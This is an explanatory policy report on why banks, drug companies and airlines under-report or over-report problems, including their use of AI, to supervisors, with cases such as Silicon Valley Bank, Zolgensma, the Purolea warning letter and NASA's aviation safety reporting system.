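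### Why a bank might declare too little

Declaring that a tool is a model costs a bank money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, the supervisor of national banks, issued guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on the risk that a faulty or misused model leads to bad decisions. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document each one, have it checked by people who did not build it, and keep monitoring it in use. Suppose that checking one tool takes a specialist six weeks. A bank that treated 100 office tools as models would need 600 weeks of checking, or about 13 specialists for a year.

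On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance puts more weight on how risky a bank's models are, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the OCC's reason, that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

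The exclusion makes it less burdensome for a bank to admit that it has a chatbot, because examiners can no longer cite the guidance as grounds to expect a full validation. But it also removes a reason to list chatbots in the bank's inventory. Generative systems made up 56 percent of the AI systems that British firms reported. If American banks are similar, a bank that built its inventory strictly around the new guidance could leave out more than half of its AI systems and still comply.

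Banks can also argue about which tools the guidance covers. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A tool that reads a borrower's accounts and writes a summary for the loan officer produces words, so a bank had a reasonable case that it wasn't a model, even if the officer approved every loan the summary favoured. Under the new guidance, a bank can also argue that a scoring tool is "generative" because it contains a language model. GAO observed that no clear line separates AI from older statistics, and that some decades-old regression methods could arguably count as AI. Examiners have to settle such arguments case by case.

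Some of a bank's AI arrives inside software it bought. A supplier might add an AI feature to a fraud-detection program in a routine update, and the bank might not notice. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 39 percent of all AI systems and 53 percent of the highly material ones. Only 24 percent of firms said they had deep knowledge of these systems, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built themselves, and 81 percent relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. Over half said they had trouble applying model-risk principles to suppliers' models, Wraight reported. The new American guidance discusses how banks should validate such products, according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), but banks can't apply it to AI features they haven't noticed.

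A supervisor can get around this by going to the supplier. Britain began overseeing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical suppliers to finance in July 2026. That oversight concerns resilience, though, and would not reveal which bank uses which model to judge borrowers. The US regulator of credit unions has no power to examine technology suppliers. GAO asked Congress in 2015 to consider granting this power and repeated the request in 2025.

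Employees also use AI that their employer never approved. If a loan officer pastes a borrower's accounts into a public chatbot, that use won't appear in any inventory of AI tools. No good measurements of this exist for banks, but a similar problem with messaging apps shows how far unapproved tools can spread. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities arm admitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that its staff had for years discussed business on WhatsApp and personal email without keeping the records the law required. They included managers responsible for enforcing the rule. The firm paid the SEC $125 million, and dozens of other firms later settled similar cases. An employer can search its network for chatbot traffic, but finding some would give it something to report.

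### Overstating AI to investors

Banks and investment firms also have a reason to overstate their use of AI, because AI may appeal to investors and customers. Regulators call this "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC settled its first such cases, one of them against Delphia, a small investment adviser based in Toronto. Delphia had told clients that it fed their spending and social media data into an AI that picked investments, but it had never done so. It paid a penalty of $225,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

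When SEC examiners asked about the system in 2021, Delphia told them it had not built one, according to the SEC's order. It corrected some of its marketing but kept making similar claims elsewhere until 2023. A firm can therefore be candid with its supervisor while misleading its customers. Delphia had little to lose by being candid, since a system that doesn't exist needs no validation. A bank that boasts of AI in its annual report but lists little of it for examiners may be hiding real systems to avoid validation, or it might equally be exaggerating in the annual report. Comparing the two documents takes a supervisor little effort and shows where to start asking questions.

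### How the confidential channel works

Banks can answer examiners' questions about AI under protections that few other industries have. Suppose an OCC examiner asks a national bank how often its AI system wrongly rejects loan applicants. The bank replies in a memo, and the examiner sends back a letter criticising the system. Both documents are confidential supervisory information, which Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes generally as the records and correspondence of bank supervision.

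The documents belong to the OCC, even when the bank has copies. The bank may show them to its directors, employees, lawyers and auditors, but it generally needs the OCC's permission to show them to anyone else. The FDIC has a similar rule for the banks it supervises, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). The bank therefore cannot publish the letter to defend itself, or a favorable one to attract customers.

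A journalist might ask the OCC for the letter under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. The act's eighth exemption covers material related to the examination of financial institutions, and courts have read it broadly, so the OCC can refuse.

A rejected applicant who sues the bank has a better chance, because a court can order disclosure. The OCC can then invoke the bank examination privilege, which judges created to keep conversations between examiners and banks frank. It protects the examiner's opinions and the bank's responses to them, but not purely factual material. The privilege is qualified, so a judge can override it for good cause. A federal appeals court set out the test in 1992, when shareholders suing a bank sought its examination records. The judge weighs how relevant the documents are, whether the evidence is available elsewhere,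 how serious the case is, what part the government played, and whether disclosure would make officials timid.

The bank may also have asked its own lawyers whether the system broke discrimination law. Their advice is privileged, but a company that shows such advice to one outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone. Most federal appeals courts have applied this rule even when the outsider was a government agency. In 2006 Congress made an exception, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which lets a bank give privileged material to a bank supervisor in the course of supervision and keep the privilege against everyone else. The bank in the example could therefore give the OCC its lawyers' analysis and still withhold it from the applicant. The statute covers federal, state and foreign bank supervisors and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but not the SEC or prosecutors, so a bank that volunteers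 the same analysis to them risks losing the privilege.

These protections lower q, the chance of a leak in the reporting inequality, but by less than it seems, because they cover the conversation with the examiner better than the facts behind it. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* explains that, under a rule the OCC proposed in 2026, the agency's restrictions would not cover records a bank made for its own business purposes. The applicant's lawyers can ask the bank directly for the AI system's error logs or the bank's inventory of models. A bank that fears having to hand over those records may decide not to create them, however discreet its examiner is. In the Cambridge survey, 65 percent of 263 financial firms did not monitor their AI for bias, though some may have used it only for tasks where bias hardly arises.

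### Changes proposed in 2026

The FDIC and the OCC both proposed loosening the rules in the summer of 2026. The FDIC's proposal, published on June 30, would be its first major update in about three decades, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026). The OCC followed on August 3, and both were still proposals in September. The Federal Reserve had not joined them, although Dailey noted in Bank Director that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has repeatedly suggested that it reconsider its own rules.

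Under both proposals, banks could share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners without asking permission each time. The OCC would require service providers to be in the United States and to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). If an examiner at one bank finds a fault in an AI model that twenty banks bought from the same supplier, that bank could show the supplier the criticism at once, and the supplier could repair the model for all twenty.

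However, more people would see each document, which would raise the chance of a leak. Sidley reports that the OCC would also drop language about criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure from its current rule. Depositors and borrowers would learn little more than they do now. The OCC did propose a 25-year limit on heightened confidentiality, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), but that is too long to help people choosing a bank.

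### Does secrecy make banks candid?

Nobody has run a clean test, partly because secrecy keeps outsiders from reading the candid reports that the system is supposed to produce. One indirect clue comes from a breach the OCC disclosed in April 2025, in which intruders had been reading its officials' emails, including sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back on what they sent the agency electronically. This is what the inequality predicts when q rises, though the banks may only have switched to safer ways of handing over the same facts. The agencies seem to have taken the worry seriously. In a 2026 statement released by the FDIC, they promised to tell a bank of any material breach involving its supervisory information within 72 hours, unless the law prevents it.

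Wells Fargo shows that confidentiality alone does not ensure that a bank reports fully to its examiners. To meet sales targets, its employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In May 2015, days after the city of Los Angeles sued the bank over the practice, Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, helped prepare a memo for the OCC's examiners. According to her later plea agreement, the memo left out how many employees had been fired or had resigned over sales misconduct, and that her division proactively investigated only a very small share of the employees whose activity raised a red flag.

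Tolstedt withheld the figures even though the memo was confidential. Confidentiality protects a bank from outsiders, but she had more to fear from her own board and the examiners. After the scandal became public in 2016, the board cancelled or reclaimed about $67 million of her pay. Arlen and Kraakman described this gap between managers' interests and the company's.

Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and fined her $100,000. She also paid the OCC $17 million and accepted a ban from banking. Her plea came eight years after the memo, and such prosecutions are rare, so an executive deciding what to put in a memo today would probably not expect to be prosecuted.

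The examiners had also missed earlier warnings. The OCC's own review, published in 2017, found that they had known in 2010 of about 700 complaints from inside the bank about employees gaming the sales incentives. They raised the matter with Tolstedt but did not establish the cause. A supervisor who receives a list of a bank's AI incidents could make the same mistake, particularly if the executive responsible for the system also explains the list.

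### What the public did not learn about Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors knew far more about Silicon Valley Bank than its depositors did. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

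That April, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair, published its review of the failure. According to the review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. As early as November 2021, examiners had criticised its planning for a loss of deposits. The bank was slow to fix its problems and the examiners were slow to force it to, but it had not necessarily hidden the problems from them.

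When its model of interest-rate risk showed it beyond its internal limits, the bank made the result look better. In April 2022 it changed the model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which shrank the reported breach even though the bank kept the same bonds. A new model had similarly halved the London Whale's reported risk ten years earlier. In this case the examiners could see the model, so the change gained the bank time but did not hide the risk from them.

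The findings were confidential, so the people who might have pressed the bank to act on them never saw them. Shareholders could read about the bond losses in the bank's accounts, but the bank could not lawfully tell them that examiners had repeatedly found its controls inadequate. According to Williams (2026), in *GAO flags disclosure gaps exposed by 2023 bank failures*, GAO found in 2026 that even disclosures to investors were overseen less closely at two of the banks that failed in 2023 than at most public companies.

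### Should supervisors publish more?

The case for publishing findings rests on those that stay open for a year. An examiner who cannot get a bank to fix a fault has few tools short of a formal order, while depositors and shareholders can punish the bank within days. Publication would also expose the supervisor to questions. If outsiders had been able to see 31 open findings, they might have asked the Federal Reserve why it had not done more. Bad news also does less damage when it comes out early. In November 2021 interest rates were still near zero and the bonds had lost little value, so a bank that lost some deposits could have sold bonds without being ruined.

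Defenders of secrecy reply that depositors may not respond to bad news in an orderly way. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors stood to lose money if they were slow to withdraw it, so a stern public letter about the bank's planning could have started the very run that examiners wanted to prevent. Defenders also argue that examiners who knew a letter might close a bank would write milder letters, or none, and that banks would dispute each finding and volunteer less information. The reporting inequality supports this last point. With the figures from the original example, a supervisor that published every report would have to pay the firm 13.6 to make reporting worthwhile.

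In 1989 Congress required bank regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders, which are rarer and more serious than ordinary findings. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that regulators then issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signals, and that the orders contained more boilerplate. Publication seems to have made supervisors quicker, which supports the reformers, but also more guarded in their writing, as the defenders feared. But the study covers orders that regulators impose and provides little evidence on whether banks stopped volunteering information.

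The case for publishing individual banks' reports of AI incidents looks weak. An AI incident is less likely than a funding problem to start a run on a bank, but it is more likely to bring lawsuits from the people the system misjudged, and fear of those lawsuits is a large part of why banks stay quiet. Supervisors could instead publish totals, such as how many incidents banks reported and what kinds of system caused them. According to Sidley, the OCC's proposal would let trade associations receive anonymised supervisory information for publication in aggregate.

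Published totals would not have warned anyone about Silicon Valley Bank. A supervisor could instead keep its finding about a fault secret until an agreed deadline, then publish it if the bank had not fixed the fault. If a bank reported a faulty model and fixed it in time, the finding would stay secret. But banks would push for late deadlines, and an examiner who feared a bank run would be tempted to grant them.

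## Drug companies' late and missing reports

American drug law sets deadlines for much of what a company must report, and many of the reports are in public databases. Outsiders can therefore count how often drug companies report late, which they cannot do for banks. The supervisor is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, inspects the factories that make them and watches for side effects once they are on sale.

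A company that hears of a serious and unexpected side effect of its drug must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days. Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015) counts death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, disability and birth defects among serious effects. An effect is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it. For example, a doctor might tell a company on March 1 that a patient taking its blood-pressure drug is in hospital with liver failure, which the label does not list. The company must report this to the FDA by March 16, even if it doubts that the drug was to blame.

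The company must also post the results of most trials, apart from the earliest small safety studies, on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing the main data collection. The data in its application to sell a drug must be truthful, complete and accurate.

### Late reports of side effects

*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) is the main count of late reports. It covers more than 1.6 million reports that manufacturers sent the FDA between 2004 and mid-2014. About 10 percent of them (160,383) missed the 15-day deadline, Medical Xpress reported. Of the late reports, 40,464 involved a death, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

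Ma and colleagues suggest that companies may take longer to check reports of deaths, but they note that the rules allow no extra time for this. A death also exposes a company to lawsuits, a new warning on the label or even the end of the drug's sales, so the company has more reason to delay reporting it. Either explanation would account for the late reports, so the count can't show which is right, but comparing drugs might. If companies are stalling, reports of deaths should be latest for the drugs that earn the most, whereas careful checking should delay the medically complicated cases whatever the drug earns.

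The count probably misses some under-reporting because it covers only reports that arrived and relies on companies for the date when the 15 days begin. A company can also avoid the deadline by classing a serious event as minor. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* mentions warning letters that accused manufacturers of this.

Still, companies sent nine in ten of these reports on time, although the FDA did little about late ones. Rita Redberg, the editor of JAMA Internal Medicine, which published the study, wrote that late reporting had led to no disciplinary action and that this weakened deterrence. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, such firms would have stayed silent, so something other than FDA penalties must have led them to report. Lawsuits are a likely reason, because a patient's lawyers can use an unreported death as evidence that the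 company knew of a danger. Large companies also employ people solely to file these reports, and those people gain nothing by holding them back.

The FDA's one severe penalty is to withdraw its approval of a drug if the manufacturer fails to report side effects. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills urged it to make an example of a couple of the worst offenders. But withdrawal would also hurt patients who rely on the drug, so a company can reasonably bet that the FDA won't withdraw a useful drug over late reports. A fine for each day of delay would probably deter more, because companies would expect the FDA to impose it.

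### Side effects that doctors never report

Most research on unreported side effects concerns doctors, not companies. American doctors can report a side effect to the FDA or the manufacturer but don't have to. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 percent of side effects went unreported.

That figure is a share of all side effects, so it cannot be compared with the 10 percent for companies, which is a share of the reports that reached the FDA. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 serious and unexpected reactions, and doctors report 6 percent of them, all to the manufacturer. The manufacturer receives 60 reports and never learns of the other 940 reactions. At the average rate, it forwards six of the 60 reports late.

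The remedies also differ. A busy doctor who isn't sure that the drug caused the problem has little to gain from reporting it but usually nothing to hide, so a shorter form may help more than the threat of punishment. Protection from punishment, which aviation offers to individuals who report, matters more when the person reporting made the mistake. Firms that use AI depend on outsiders to tell them about failures, much as drug companies depend on doctors, but an applicant turned down by a faulty model may never suspect the model and so may not complain.

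### Missing trial results

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked every trial whose results were due under a rule that took effect in January 2017. By September 2019, sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials on time (41 percent) and 964 late, and had not reported the other 1,523.

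Drug companies did better at reporting trial results than universities, hospitals and governments. Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020) reports that trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to meet the deadline. If sponsors mostly stayed silent to hide bad results, companies should have done worse, since they have sales to protect. Neglect better explains most of the late and missing reports. Sponsors with many trials, which can afford staff to handle the paperwork, also reported far more reliably than sponsors with few. Companies may still have left out the trials with embarrassing results, and a count of missing results cannot show whether they did.

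In this case detection was almost perfect. Anyone can look up when a trial ended and whether its results are on the registry, and DeVito and colleagues run a website that tracks each sponsor's overdue trials. Yet compliance was poor and not improving, which they attribute to a lack of enforcement. Better detection encourages reporting only if being caught has consequences. Without a penalty, a sponsor that the FDA is certain to catch risks only its reputation.

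The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, if a sponsor ignores a formal notice for more than 30 days. InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished* found that sponsors had escaped punishment up to 2020. The FDA sent its first formal notice, to the biotechnology company Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

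The FDA may already have trial results that are missing from the registry, because a company applying to sell a drug gives the agency its trial data directly. Missing entries do the most harm to doctors, patients and other researchers. The registry figures are therefore weaker evidence about companies' candour towards supervisors than the figures on side effects.

### Zolgensma

Zolgensma is a gene therapy for infants with spinal muscular atrophy, a leading genetic cause of infant death. AveXis, a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Novartis, developed it. At $2.1 million a dose, it was the most expensive drug in the world (Dyer, 2019, *Novartis delayed notifying about gene therapy data manipulation until after approval*).

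The FDA approved AveXis's gene therapy Zolgensma on May 24, 2019. Five weeks later, on June 28, AveXis told the agency that someone had manipulated data from animal tests in its application. AveXis had known this before the approval, according to the FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*. It had known for about two months when the drug was approved, according to *FDA ready to crack down as Novartis reveals manipulated Zolgensma data* (2019), a news report copied on the blog Awesome Capital.

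AveXis (2019) said the data came from an early test of Zolgensma's potency, which it had stopped using in June 2018. The company had used the data to show that the version it planned to sell was comparable to an earlier one made by a different process (Erman, 2019, *U.S. FDA says some data testing Novartis' $2 million gene therapy*). The FDA concluded that the problem affected only a small part of the application and left the drug on sale, because the trials in children still showed that its benefits outweighed its risks. But if the FDA had known in time, it would have had to delay its decision and investigate.

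The reporting inequality helps explain why a company might wait to report. This example uses the same invented figures as before and assumes that any report becomes public, since the FDA's stated policy is to disclose such concerns as far as the law permits. Scrutiny before approval also delays the launch of a $2.1 million drug, so the example raises the cost of scrutiny from 12 to 200.

| What the company does | Penalty | Lawsuits and reputation | Scrutiny | Total |
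|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports before approval, with full amnesty | 0 | 30 | 200 | 230 |
| Reports after approval, with full amnesty | 0 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Stays silent and is caught after approval | 100 | 30 | 12 | 142 |

On these figures, the company would not report before approval even if it were certain to be caught afterwards. Once it has approval, reporting costs less than staying silent if the chance of getting caught is above about 30 percent. Any firm that needs a supervisor's permission to launch an AI system could face a similar choice.

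The figures fit what AveXis did, but they don't show why. Novartis said it had wanted to finish its own investigation before going to the FDA, much as drug companies may want to check a report of a death. For side effects, the law counts the deadline from when the company first hears of the problem, so time spent checking counts toward it. In 2010 the FDA proposed a similar rule for suspected falsification of study data, with a limit of 45 days, but it had not made the rule final by 2019. If AveXis learned of the problem two months before approval, a 45-day limit would have run out about two weeks before the FDA's decision.

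Novartis (2019) described the June report as voluntary self-disclosure. It was voluntary in that AveXis came forward before the FDA had found the problem, so a scheme that gave credit for every such report would have rewarded the company. To discourage such delays, a supervisor could refuse credit to a firm that holds back a report until after a decision the report would have affected. CGTLive's *FDA Addresses Zolgensma Gene Therapy Data Manipulation* reported that the FDA's acting commissioner, Ned Sharpless, threatened civil or criminal penalties. The agency closed its inspection in 2020 without imposing any.

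### What the FDA asks about AI

Drug companies use AI to choose patients for trials, analyse results, inspect products and sort incoming reports of side effects. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on such uses, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance was still a draft in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

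Under the draft, a company first states what question its model will answer, what part the model will play and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It then plans tests to match the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and on what happens if the decision is wrong. The company runs the tests, writes up the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. An error could again do serious harm, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, which lowers the risk to medium.

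The FDA may ask very little about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask how the model works, what data the company trained it on, how the company tested it and what its limits are. A company therefore saves work if it can describe the model's role as small. It can do so honestly by adding an independent check, as with the vials. But it can also say that a doctor makes the final decision when in practice the doctor nearly always follows the model. In the draft, the FDA guards against this to some extent by asking companies to test how the person and the model perform together.

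The draft does not cover AI that companies use to discover drugs or to save office work, such as drafting an application, as long as the AI does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A company whose chatbot summarises side effects for an application must decide for itself whether this use is exempt, though the FDA encourages companies to ask. Officials have been clearer about other uses. Tala Fakhouri of the FDA said the agency "will want to know about" AI-derived measures of whether a drug works, according to RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*.

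Companies may tell the FDA least about the AI that handles side-effect reports. According to the draft, they generally keep their paperwork on drug-safety systems and show it to the agency on request, for example during an inspection. They remain responsible for meeting the 15-day deadline whatever technology they use.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages a month about its drugs, and 200 of them describe serious and unexpected side effects. Its AI system finds 190 of these and discards the other ten along with 9,800 harmless messages. The company sends the 190 to the FDA within days, so its record looks perfect. A rival with slow clerks finds all 200 but sends 20 late, and looks worse by the measure that Ma and colleagues used. The first company would have to reread about 1,000 discarded messages to find each missed case, and would then have to admit that its report of that case was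 late.

### Meetings without rulings

Since June 2024, companies have been able to discuss such systems with the FDA through its Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program. The FDA's *Emerging Drug Safety Technology Meetings; Program Announcement* (2024) opened the program to companies with at least one approved drug, and to universities, contractors and software suppliers that support their safety work. Applicants send a request of up to five pages, and the FDA gives those it selects a meeting of up to 90 minutes. According to the FDA's *Emerging Drug Safety Technology Meetings (EDSTM)*, the discussion does not bind either side, and the request stays separate from any drug application.

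These terms make it a little less risky for a company to talk about its AI. But the FDA will not use the meetings to advise on whether a system satisfies the reporting rules, which is what a nervous company would most want to know. Its published terms also don't promise that inspectors will disregard what a company reveals, so a company that suspects its software is losing reports gets no protection for saying so. The companies that apply for the chance to influence future policy are therefore likely to be those with the least to hide.

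The programme is also small, with a limit of nine participants a year. According to the founding notice, an agency that collects information from fewer than ten parties does not need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. By July 2025 the FDA had received "several" requests, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2025). It planned for 25 requests and 12 meetings a year, and estimated that a company would spend 10 hours on a request and 30 on its presentation. The limit was still nine in the terms for 2026.

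Because there are so few places, a low number of requests is weak evidence about whether companies are afraid to declare AI. A statement by Robert Ball, deputy director of the FDA office that monitors drug safety, is somewhat better evidence. He said in the FDA's *CDER’s Emerging Drug Safety Technology Meeting Program* that companies may be unsure whether AI tools are good enough to help them meet their legal duties, and that this affects whether they adopt the tools. He was describing firms that hesitate to use AI rather than firms that use it in secret, but uncertainty about the rules could lead to either.

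### A warning letter about unchecked AI

The FDA has sent a company a warning letter for failing to check what AI produced, but it does not appear to have sent one to any company for hiding its use of AI. In October 2025, FDA investigators visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company told them that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, the FDA told the company that it had broken drug manufacturing rules by not reviewing those documents.

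Investigators also found that Purolea had never validated its manufacturing process, meaning it had not shown that the process reliably made a sound product. The company replied that it had not known of this requirement because, in the FDA's words, its AI agent "never told you it was required". The FDA rejected this excuse and said that if the company resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produced.

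The Purolea letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI and the first to discuss its use in quality systems in detail, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that the earlier letters dealt with whether an AI product was a medical device. A lawyer quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the Purolea letter did not mean that the FDA opposed AI.

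Keeping quiet about its AI would hardly have saved Purolea, because investigators also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had sold its products without testing them for harmful microbes. It had already stopped making drugs by the time the warning letter arrived. Other companies could still conclude that Purolea should have kept quiet, because the letter has a separate heading for the inappropriate use of AI and the FDA publishes its warning letters, whereas a bank examiner's criticism normally stays confidential.

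A better-run company might have more to lose by mentioning AI, because AI could be the only thing an inspector found to criticise. Other drug makers also cannot tell from Purolea's case whether they rely on the same AI agent, because the FDA blacked out what was apparently the agent's name in the published letter.

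## Aviation's protected safety reports

Drug companies get little legal protection when they volunteer bad news to the FDA. Since 1975, the United States has protected people in aviation who report their own mistakes, and it later extended similar protection to airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervises the industry. It licenses pilots, mechanics and airlines, and can fine them or suspend their licences.

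### A near miss that only one airline knew about

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. They descended too early, and the plane hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

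The FAA started an incident reporting program in May 1975. It offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported promptly, and it promised not to use their reports against them. Reynard recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon showed misgivings about reporting to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead.

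NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the scheme. The FAA offered a waiver before and after NASA took over collecting the reports, so the distrust seems to have been mostly about who received them.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument and flies 500 feet below the altitude that air traffic control assigned, but nobody gets hurt. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) allows the pilot to send NASA a report online or by post. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can do the same. The form has a strip for the pilot's name and contact details.

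Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may phone the pilot with questions. If the report reveals a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it without revealing the source. NASA then removes the names of people and companies from the text, returns the strip to the pilot with a date stamp without keeping a copy, and destroys the original report. Intruders like those who read the OCC's emails would therefore find few names. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA.

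Now suppose that a controller saw the descent on radar and told the FAA. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
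- The pilot can prove, with the stamped strip, that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

The 10-day period starts when the violation occurs, or when the pilot knew or should have known of it, so a pilot cannot gain time by choosing not to find out. The protection also depends on what the report describes.

| What the report describes | Does NASA keep the reporter's name from the FAA? | Will the FAA waive the penalty? |
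|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake without an accident | Yes | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | Yes | No |
| An accident | No, NASA passes the report to crash investigators and the FAA | No |
| A crime | No, NASA passes the report to the Justice Department and the FAA | No |

For an honest mistake, a report works like free insurance. With the basic model's penalty of 100 and 20 percent chance of detection, a pilot who stays silent faces an expected penalty of 20. Filing a report takes a little time, does not make detection more likely, and removes the penalty if the FAA has heard of the mistake from someone else. Kaplow and Shavell would have charged the pilot 20 for this certainty. The FAA charges nothing, so it gives up some deterrence in return for information. Some deterrence remains because a recorded violation rules out another waiver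 for five years.

Reynard distinguishes between two promises that people tend to call immunity. The FAA promises not to use a report against the person who wrote it, and to waive the penalty even if it learns of the violation elsewhere. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, and the reporting system survived. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without any waiver, but that the promise not to use the report was essential.

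### Schemes that identify the airline

NASA removes company names from ASRS reports, so the FAA cannot use them to identify which airline needs to change its procedures. Three other schemes work at company level, so they are a closer parallel for a firm reporting on its AI.

The Aviation Safety Action Program lets an airline's employees report violations to the airline and the FAA without fear of reprisal. A committee reviews each report and may recommend a fix. The program protects the employee who first learns of a fault, which a discount for the company does not. But NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that fear of liability can still keep employees from being fully frank, and that a company may suppress reports that make it look bad. Other airlines learn nothing from reports that a company does not share, as happened before the TWA crash.

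Such a program can also protect too much. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, audited this one after an FAA inspector complained that it had accepted a report of a fatal accident. The resulting audit report, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), told the FAA to emphasise that the program was not an amnesty, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2009).

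Flight-data monitoring can detect safety problems without relying on staff to report them. Equipment on the aircraft records its speed, height and other measurements, and the airline's analysts search the recordings for events such as landings that were too fast. FAA rules bar the agency from using data from an approved program to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. GAO found in 2010 that the cost of equipment and worries about sanctions had kept some airlines, especially smaller ones, from participating fully in the voluntary programs.

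The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program covers violations by the airline itself. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) promises no action against an airline that meets five conditions:

- It reported the violation within 24 hours of detecting it, and before the FAA learned of it by other means.
- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
- The violation does not call the airline's qualifications into question.
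- The airline stopped the violation at once.
- The airline has, or is developing, a plan to prevent a repeat and to check that the plan worked.

The FAA ordinarily refuses disclosures made during or in anticipation of an investigation, so an airline cannot safely wait for an investigator to call before disclosing.

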